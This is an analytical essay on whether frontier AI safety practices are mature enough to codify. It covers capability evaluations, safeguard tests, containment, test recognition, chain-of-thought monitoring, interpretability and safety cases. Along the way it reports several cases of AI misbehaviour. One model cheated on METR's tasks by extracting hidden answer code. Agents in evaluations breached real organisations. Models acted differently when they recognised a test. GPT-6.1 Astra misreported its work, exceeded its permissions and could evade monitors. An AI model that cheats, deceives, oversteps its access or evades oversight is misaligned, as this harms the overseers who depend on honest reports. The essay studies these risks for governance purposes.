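A practice is hard to codify if the people who invented it keep withdrawing it. Stelling and colleagues found several framework revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

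Anthropic had the highest score, based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

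A committee that had copied the best-scoring framework in the summer of 2025 would therefore have codified a pause rule that the framework's author dropped about nine months after publishing that version. The commitment clearly failed the test of agreement, but this does not show that pausing is a bad precaution. If a company drops a precaution because its competitors would overtake it, a rule that applied to all of them might remove that obstacle. Similarly, the tug owners of 1928 did not carry radios, and the court was right not to treat this as evidence about whether radios were a good precaution.

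A modest rule could make such changes easier to judge by requiring developers to keep old versions available and to list and explain every change. Stelling and colleagues note that without this, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat.

### Three kinds of open problem

Ziosi and colleagues compare frontier AI practice with established standards at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, to identify problems that low scores alone do not explain. Committees wrote most existing AI risk standards for narrower systems. The review lists 39 open problems, attributing 18 to conflicts with established risk management, 12 to poor implementation and eight to a lack of scientific or technical consensus, and leaving one unlabelled.

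Experts have not agreed, for example, how much access to a model outside assessors need or how to protect that access, so a rule that fixed the level now would be a guess. Assessors who can only type questions into a model and read its answers are likely to miss dangers. They may find more if they can inspect its inner workings and training data, but that access also increases the risk that secrets leak or somebody steals the model.

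Frontier AI developers depart from established practice in how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. These thresholds don't specify how likely someone is to use the model to cause harm or how many people would be hurt, so an engineer who finds that a safeguard halves the risk has no limit to compare the result with.

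Some developers avoid absolute limits by asking only how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let the total risk rise unnoticed. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, ten successive releases can all pass while the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level. A standards body could prevent this by fixing the baseline, but it would still need a way to measure the risk.

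The review lists incident reporting among the problems it attributes to poor implementation, a label it reserves for shortcomings that persist "despite consensus and alignment". For incident reporting, the label seems to overstate the existing agreement, because according to the same review there is no shared definition of a reportable incident. It fits better where companies apply known methods inconsistently. For example, developers monitor similar risks, but reaching a threshold may lead one to stop and another to add safeguards.

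The three causes call for different responses from a legislator. Where implementation is poor, a rule can help immediately, as a boiler law could have made careless owners do what careful ones already did. Where consensus is missing, funding research will usually help more than a rule. Conflicts are the hardest to handle, because somebody must first decide whether AI developers should adopt the older method or whether it is unsuited to AI. Ziosi and colleagues list problems that need work but do not propose solutions. They warn that an area with few listed problems may be poorly explored, so the counts do not measure maturity.

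This supports codifying only some parts of the frameworks. A rule could already require each developer to publish its policy, name the person who can stop a release, arrange an internal audit and explain every revision. Other industries have long experience with such process requirements, though nobody has measured their effect in AI companies. A numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe would have to wait, because nobody could reliably check whether a developer had met it.

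### Protecting model weights

Some security controls for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, come from ordinary information security, such as restricting and recording access to servers. These controls have been used against human thieves for decades, and NIST is building on them. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a draft that adds AI priorities to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, and Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes another on security gaps between AI data centres and older high-performance computing systems. A committee could require the well-established controls now, but it should be much more cautious about newer controls meant to stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside computer, a danger that Stelling and colleagues include under containment.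 Ordinary security usually assumes that the thief is an outsider or a dishonest employee, whereas here it would be software running on the company's own servers, perhaps with legitimate access to many of the company's tools. Success against human thieves is weak evidence that a control would work against a model, so developers would first have to test it against capable models and let outsiders examine the results.

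## Are capability evaluations and safeguard tests mature?

Frontier safety frameworks depend on capability evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, and on safeguard tests, which check whether refusals, filters and other barriers stop people from using those abilities. The large developers broadly agree on how to organise capability evaluations. They have much less evidence that a score predicts harm, or that a safeguard that passed a test will stop the next attacker.

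### How a capability evaluation works

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, in which the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practice, the assessment starts with a threat model. Experts describe who the attacker is, which steps the attack needs and what stops most people today. They might decide that the main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill.

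The evaluators then choose tasks. The option that takes the least effort is to compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the evaluation may end there. A bottleneck assessment tests the critical skill more directly, for instance with questions about failed virology experiments. The most realistic option is a threat simulation, in which people attempt a safe imitation of the attack's main steps, some with the model and some without.

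The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance. Evaluators often use a version with fewer refusals and give it extra tools, because a determined attacker might do the same. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time, though this helps an attacker only if he can recognise the right answer. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may allow fewer attempts, less computing time and poorer tools than later users will have, and so underestimate what the model can do.

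A score of 60% means little unless evaluators know how people score on the same tasks, so they need a human baseline. They have to decide how expert the people should be, how much time they get and whether they may search the internet. A model that outscores virologists working from memory may not outscore virologists who can use a search engine.

Finally, the developer compares the result with a capability threshold and decides what to do. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI found that none of them reached "High" in AI self-improvement.

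These parts differ widely in maturity:

| Part | Agreement | Validated measure | Stable threat model | Track record and readiness | Ready to codify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and reporting | Fairly wide on what reports should add | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Many reports, uneven in detail | Yes |
| Elicitation and baselines | On the principles, not on how much effort is enough | Partial | Partly, since attackers' tools improve | In regular use | A duty to explain the choices |
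| Tasks and benchmarks | Often short-lived | Weak | No | Wide use, frequent replacement | No |
| Thresholds | On the main risk areas, not on levels or baselines | None that gives a probability of harm | No | Short, with frequent revisions | No |
| Safeguard tests | On the need | None for the effect on harm | No, since attackers adapt | Short | Disclosure and retesting, not a pass mark |
| Containment of tests | On the need for isolation | Partial, since staff can test isolation directly | Only for basic controls | Serious failures in 2026 | Basic controls |

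### Novices in a laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models' knowledge helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

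The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The tasks imitated the main steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

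The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The trial found no sign that models helped novices finish the sequence, but it could not exclude a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or raised it to more than two and a half times that level.

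The trial was inconclusive mainly because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

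The other results suggest modest help. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a pooled analysis, models made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

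The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not translate directly into success in laboratory work, but much weaker evidence that models are safe. Participants got a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and a more practised user might have got more help. The models also date from mid-2025, so a committee cannot apply the result to those of late 2026.

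The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three developers, helped to fund the trial. Each of the two funders had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design. Registering the main outcome and the analysis plan before anyone saw which group was which also made it harder for the funders to influence the results.

### One model, three time horizons

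In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it could complete half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

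| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they exclude the four tasks where it cheated, and 70% if they count cheating as success.

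There is no clearly right way to score an attempt in which a model cheated. Scoring it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success rewards a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Leaving it out wastes scarce data. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data.

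METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied partly on the developer's own scores because the independent measurement had failed. If a law had set a limit at 50 hours, whether the model exceeded it would have depended on a scoring rule that the law probably would not have mentioned.

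OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve METR's account. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models. Ziosi and colleagues note a proposal to give outside assessors a legal right to publish critical findings. That right would remove this weakness, but it would not settle how to measure anything.

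### Two benchmarks with faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and developers soon routinely reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using it because models had increasingly seen the problems in training. The paper connects this to safety because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes tracking progress in autonomous programming.

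OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to Useful Machines, a blog that summarises the audit, 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. Some tests rejected corrections that worked. These 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share of faulty problems could be higher because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with.

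OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Its public part has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

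Faults like these can make a threshold useless. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 75%, but 30% of the tasks are unsolvable. A model that solves all the others scores only 70%, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Leaked answers raise scores, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Both benchmarks test programming, so the audits do not show how many tasks are faulty in tests of biological or cyber risk. Keeping these tests private protects them from leaks but prevents outsiders from auditing them.

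### Why NIST's outline leaves out the methods

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates leading models, has published a list of open measurement questions by Keller and colleagues. The questions include how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, how to detect that a model has seen the test, when one AI system can reliably grade another, and how to measure the causal effect of safeguards. These questions are central to whether a test protects anyone, so a standard that prescribed tests now would have to assume answers to them.

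Keller and colleagues also describe simpler faults. Some evaluators publish scores without error bars, many have no human baseline, and reports often omit details readers need to judge the result. Researchers already know how to calculate an error bar for a test score, so a rule could require better reporting while the harder questions remain unresolved.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for the second of its two zero drafts, takes roughly this approach. The proposed standard would define terms, explain what different kinds of evaluation can establish, and help an organisation derive requirements from its objectives. NIST thought the field was moving too fast to standardise specific methods, so it planned to summarise them in an appendix rather than recommend any in the main text.

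NIST notes that AI developers use "red teaming" inconsistently, and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields, so a law that required red teaming without defining it would let each developer choose a meaning. The main risk of NIST's approach is that a firm could carefully follow a general framework and still choose a poor test. But naming a specific method would not have prevented this either, since both coding benchmarks were once recommended.

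### Where developers set their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold describes an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the model is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place. A capability evaluation can show only whether a model has reached the first threshold. Whether it meets the second also depends on how well the safeguards work and how well society could cope with an attack.

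Developers also need a baseline, because a model is dangerous only in comparison with what people could do without it. In June 2025 the six members whose frameworks the Forum compared chose different ones:

| Developer | How it took account of existing risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compared the model, before safeguards, with a fixed 2023 baseline |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similar system without comparable protection |
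| Google | Could make some measures depend on whether other developers adopted them |
| Microsoft | Compared the model with currently available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Meta | Asked whether the model made possible outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, did not |
| Amazon | Asked whether the model offered a material gain over public research and existing tools |

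Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 2% of the time with the tools of 2023, 6% with a rival's current model and 7% with a new one. The new model makes success 3.5 times as likely as the 2023 tools do, but only about a sixth more likely than the rival's model does. Two developers using different baselines could run the same perfect test and reach opposite decisions, so better measurement alone would not produce a common threshold. Several of these companies have since revised their policies, but someone still has to choose a baseline.

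Vague wording of thresholds is another problem. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, gives the example of OpenAI's original phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable observers could interpret differently. He proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous capability into precursor capabilities, the smaller skills it requires. Developers could then test for these skills and agree in advance what to do when a model acquires one. A shared list would also help outsiders compare companies.

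Pistillo discusses the main objections. Researchers may understand capabilities too poorly to list them accurately, experts may never agree on the list, and formal standards are slow to write. In response, he proposes starting with the capabilities experts already agree on and letting an industry group publish a first version of the list, then hand it to a standards body later.

This would help with the delay, but the list could still be wrong. In the biology trial, the researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without a model. Molecular cloning and virus production were much harder than expected. A list of precursors written before the trial might have included the wrong skill as a warning sign. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that an attacker could combine two models, each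 of which lacks a skill that the other has. A provisional list would be useful for research, and experiments like the biology trial could correct it, but it is too early to attach legal duties to it.

### What passing a safeguard test shows

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its safety depends largely on its safeguards. Testers try to get past them by rewording a forbidden request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or giving a false purpose. If they fail, the developer has learned that these testers did not find a way through with the time and access they had.

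If a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a single success gives him, since a rude answer does little damage but a complete set of instructions for a weapon might be all he needs.

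Real attackers are more dangerous than this calculation suggests, because their attempts are not independent. They learn from each refusal, and anyone who finds a working method can publish it. A safeguard that blocks 99.9% of a fixed list of requests may fail almost every time against one new method.

Adaptive red teaming is therefore more informative than a fixed list of tests. The testers should know how the safeguard works, change their approach as they go, and attack again after the developer fixes the flaws they found. Even then, the results will become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum notes that techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities often improve rapidly after its release, and recommends building in a margin or treating results as valid for a limited time. A rule could require retesting at intervals and after any major change to a safeguard.

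There is even less evidence about the effect on actual harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that many controls are recent and that some have no sustained record in real use. The Frontier Model Forum, which has reason to present its members' safeguards favourably, still lists empirical methods for validating them as work in progress. It is therefore too early to set a pass mark. Developers could already report how many people attacked a safeguard, their skill, hours and access, and what they found. These figures would distinguish a month of expert attacks from an afternoon of trying old ones, though they would not prove that a safeguard is strong.

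### Keeping the test contained

Capability evaluations can cause harm. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into an outside company, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached several real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. None of these organisations had agreed to be tested.

Containment matters more in capability evaluations because the model being tested can be more dangerous than the version on sale. To learn the worst a model can do, evaluators may remove its refusals, give it tools and tell it to pursue a difficult goal. Realistic tests add to the risk, because giving an agent internet access provides better evidence about real attacks but also lets it reach real targets.

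The incidents show that containment failed at two leading developers, which probably have more security staff than most firms that might have to follow a standard. The record is too incomplete to give a failure rate, which would require the total number of comparable test runs and some assurance that staff had noticed every escape. Some of Anthropic's cases dated back to April, but the company did not disclose them until the end of July. These dates do not show when its staff first noticed the cases, but a long gap is a good reason to ask how quickly an evaluator would detect the next one.

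Some of the remedies are ordinary engineering. Before each evaluation, staff can check the test environment's isolation by trying to reach an outside computer from inside it. They can also record all network traffic, keep the stop control outside the agent's reach and use imitation targets. A committee could write these controls into a standard now, along with a duty to tell affected organisations promptly. The committee should not assume that an environment that passes the isolation check will contain any future model, because a capable agent may find a route that staff did not try.

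### The case for waiting and the case for minimum rules

Those who want to wait can point to the two coding benchmarks. If a law had required SWE-bench Verified in 2025, developers would have had a legal reason to keep using a test that was losing its value. They would also have had a reason to train their models for it, or to make a dangerous model score badly. Some car makers responded to a similar incentive by strengthening only the side of the car that the crash test struck. An official pass might be worse than no test if buyers and regulators stopped looking for other evidence.

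This argument is convincing against prescribing particular tasks, scores or thresholds, but less convincing against rules on method and reporting, because careful reporting revealed the weaknesses. METR published all three time horizons instead of choosing one. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, so nobody could quietly replace a disappointing result with a better one. OpenAI examined individual tasks and reported the faults. If disclosure remains voluntary, a developer can omit the details that would reveal a weak test.

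A minimum rule could require a developer to report:

- the threat model, and why the tasks represent it
- the version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and any refusals removed
- the human baseline, or a statement that there was none
- the uncertainty of the result, and how it changes if cheating attempts or doubtful tasks count differently
- who carried out the evaluation, who paid for it and who could block publication.

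Developers could reasonably object to publishing everything, because a full description of a biological test could help an attacker and published questions may end up in the next model's training data. They could instead publish a summary and give the sensitive parts to a regulator or an outside assessor. That works only if the recipient is competent and can keep secrets, and the field has few qualified evaluators.

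Reporting also costs money, and a firm could fill in every field of a report on a worthless test. Inspectors would therefore have to read some reports and repeat some evaluations. Developers should also keep the records of each run so that evaluators can rescore it if someone discovers that a task was broken or that the model cheated.

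## Are alignment assessments and safety cases mature?

Suppose a developer lets an agent repair a customer's software but forbids it to open the payroll database. One success in a capability evaluation is enough to show that the agent can get into the database, but an alignment assessment has to show that the agent will stay out even when opening it would be the quickest way to complete its task.

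This property is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises. One day of good behaviour does not establish a good disposition, although a single break-in reveals a bad one, so developers add other evidence. They monitor the reasoning that models write down, and some also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A safety case then combines the evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

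| Test | Alignment assessments | Monitoring of written reasoning | Interpretability | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | On the need, not on a pass mark | On its value, not on a minimum level | Not on which methods to trust | On the basic structure, less on how to apply it to AI |
| Validated measure | None known to predict behaviour in use | Partial, from staged misbehaviour | None for a model's aims | None for the effect on harm |
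| Stable threat model | No, since models may recognise tests | No, since a new model can reveal less | No, since each new model needs fresh checks | Hardly needed for the format, but needed for each case |
| Track record | Short, with known misses | In regular use, but weaker since September 2026 | Short, mainly as one part of monitoring | Decades in older industries, very short in AI |
| Readiness | In use at leading developers | In use, but to be reassessed for each model | Mostly research, with some tools in service | High in older industries, low for frontier AI |
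| Ready to codify | A duty to test and report | A duty to measure and report | No | The format and an independent review |

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, just as learner drivers are usually more careful with an examiner in the car. It might detect the test because the customer's data look invented.

Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 2% of ordinary tasks, but in 0.1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the assessment will measure a rate of about 0.29% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%), about a seventh of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the error bars without correcting this bias.

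OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, include tracking whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The simplest way to detect recognition is to look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. This gives only a minimum estimate of how often it happens, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

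Evaluators can also make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks probably give a model fewer signs that it is in a test, so this simulation is better evidence than an invented scenario.

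But the flag count alone cannot show whether Astra behaved better or the monitor missed more of its violations, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is harder to monitor. If each model committed 1,000 violations and the monitor caught 800 of Sol's but 400 of Astra's, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour. There is no evidence that this happened, and Astra also did better on separate tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope.

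The most useful check is to compare evaluation results from before release with how the model behaves in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

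This was a sensible response, but it is evidence that the earlier tests had poor predictive validity. The new tests cover failures that staff have already seen, and the next model may fail differently.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. Jain said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

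The decision shows that alignment assessments already influence what a leading developer releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Blocking a release is costly, so OpenAI evidently took the results seriously.

It does not show that the tests are validated. Somebody would have to observe the model in ordinary use to find out whether the tests predicted its behaviour correctly, and OpenAI prevented most of that use by withholding the model.

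OpenAI may still have been right, because a test needs less validation before a developer acts on a bad result than before it relies on a good one. Suppose a test catches half of all misaligned models, because the others behave well when tested, and wrongly fails 5% of well-aligned ones. A developer who initially thinks a model is 50% likely to be misaligned should raise that to about 91% if the model fails, and lower it only to about 34% if the model passes. A law could therefore reasonably require developers to investigate failures long before it allows them to treat a pass as proof of safety.

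OpenAI's own policy is consistent with this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring its models.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor, often another AI system, can read these steps and raise an alarm before the model acts, for example if the model writes that it intends to open the payroll database. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

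In the spring of 2026 there was a good argument that this practice was becoming mature. By April, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which it took as support for monitoring. Text that a model cannot easily control is more likely to reflect what the model is doing.

Astra's results weakened this argument within months. The trade news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% on this kind of control and Astra scored 60.9%. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when testers pushed it to.

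OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The findings are evidence that Astra can sometimes evade a monitor, but much weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary work. Still, good average behaviour does not fully replace a monitor, which is mainly there for cases in which alignment has failed.

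Like SHA-1, monitoring became less mature even though nobody had made it worse, because the same software gives less assurance when the monitored model's written reasoning reveals less. If a committee had required developers to rely on written reasoning in April 2026, it would have had to reconsider that requirement by September.

According to Fortune (2026), safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, an architecture that repeats some of its internal processing. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

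Part of the practice is already codified. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice requires developers to file these reports with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. This reporting duty has remained useful because the recipient needs to know when monitorability falls.

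A minimum level would be harder to write. Evaluators can stage misbehaviour, so they know the right answer, and count how often a monitor notices it. But the result depends on the monitor, the scenario and the amount of text. OpenAI found significantly lower monitorability for Astra at most but not all output lengths, so a developer who could choose the length could choose a flattering figure. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed making monitorability the first of several safety checks shared between companies. According to ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open both the threshold and how a developer would pass.

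A process requirement could protect monitorability in the meantime. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to write such reasoning whether or not it reflects what the model does. OpenAI's guidelines therefore include preventing training on the chain of thought. But the company discovered that it had accidentally shown this text to automated graders in some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign that the accident had damaged monitorability. Even a simple prohibition thus needs checks for accidental breaches, and outsiders can usefully review the results.

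### Looking inside the model

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, interpretability might provide the missing information. A model represents text internally as large sets of numbers, called activations, which change as it works. Researchers can train a classifier to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany a certain kind of behaviour. In principle, such a classifier could detect a problem that appears nowhere in the text.

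OpenAI already uses this approach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every token, the small unit of text a model produces. They pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring system increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by an estimated 20%.

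The second stage is necessary because even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms at this scale. If it wrongly flags one token in a million and a company monitors ten billion tokens a day, it will raise 10,000 false alarms each day. People could not investigate all of them within half an hour. The investigators' accuracy therefore matters as much as the classifier's, so testing the classifier alone would not establish how well the system works.

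Such classifiers are suitable as an extra alarm, but using one to certify that a model has no harmful aims would require much stronger evidence. Researchers would need models whose aims they already know. They could train some models to have a hidden aim, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many an interpretability team identifies. A planted aim may be easier to find than a real one, as with errors planted in engineering drawings. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for new models, whose internal patterns may differ.

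In 2024, NIST said that explaining an AI system's output still needed foundational work. That view is still reasonable when judging any rule that would treat an interpretability result as proof of alignment. A committee could define terms and ask developers to report which methods they used, without requiring a particular method.

### Claim, argument and evidence

No single practice can establish that a model is aligned, so developers need a way to combine several. One way is a safety case, which has three parts. The claim states what is safe, for what use and under what conditions. The evidence consists of test results, operating records and analyses. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

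A boiler operator might claim that a boiler in a particular plant will not burst at pressures up to 10 bar. The operator argues that only excess pressure could burst it, that a valve releases this pressure, and that an electronic monitor shuts off the burner if the valve sticks. The evidence includes pressure tests of the shell and records of the valve and the monitor. Once the operator has written this out, a reviewer can see that nothing in the case rules out deposits that disable both devices at once. The reviewer could easily miss this gap if given the same evidence without the argument.

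British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists healthcare, car making and high-rise building among the industries that have adopted them since. They suit a regulatory system that sets goals and leaves operators to explain how they will meet them. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram, which shows how smaller claims, and ultimately evidence, support each claim.

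Safety cases have a long track record, but it is hard to measure how many accidents they have prevented, for the same reasons as with independent review. Safety engineers call the typical failure "paper safety", a bureaucratic document that merely confirms a decision already made. Others complain of "shelf-ware", a safety case that nobody consults after approval. The format is mature enough that its users know how it goes wrong, which is useful to anyone who wants to copy it.

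### Borrowing the format for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes using safety cases in both company policies and government regulation, and cites their use in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic published some early examples but called them sketches of an argument's structure. It noted that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally set an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. The British government's AI Security Institute has also developed templates.

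Feakins and colleagues object that this work relies on the reputation of safety cases without following enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature instead concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. Confidence in an aircraft engine rests on its test results and on the many earlier decisions engineers made to reduce the chance of failure. The safety case records the reasons for those decisions. If AI developers leave out this earlier work, the record of nuclear power and aviation is poor evidence that their own safety cases will work.

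As a smaller example of the same problem, the paper cites a published AI framework that supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, without arguing why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence might be a low test score, but someone still has to explain why the test represents real attackers.

AI developers have a partial answer. Tests after training inevitably carry more weight for a model because nobody directly chooses what it learns, whereas engineers choose the shape and material of an engine's blades. But developers choose the architecture, the training data and what to reward. Feakins and colleagues say managers should consider, before development, the risk of an architecture that performs better but makes its reasoning harder to follow. The dispute over Astra shows why the choice of architecture belongs in a safety case.

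The paper also criticises a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a good case depends on its context and changes with new evidence. This is a strong objection to codifying the argument but a weaker one to codifying the format, since a standard can require a claim, an argument, evidence and a named reviewer while leaving the content to the developer.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

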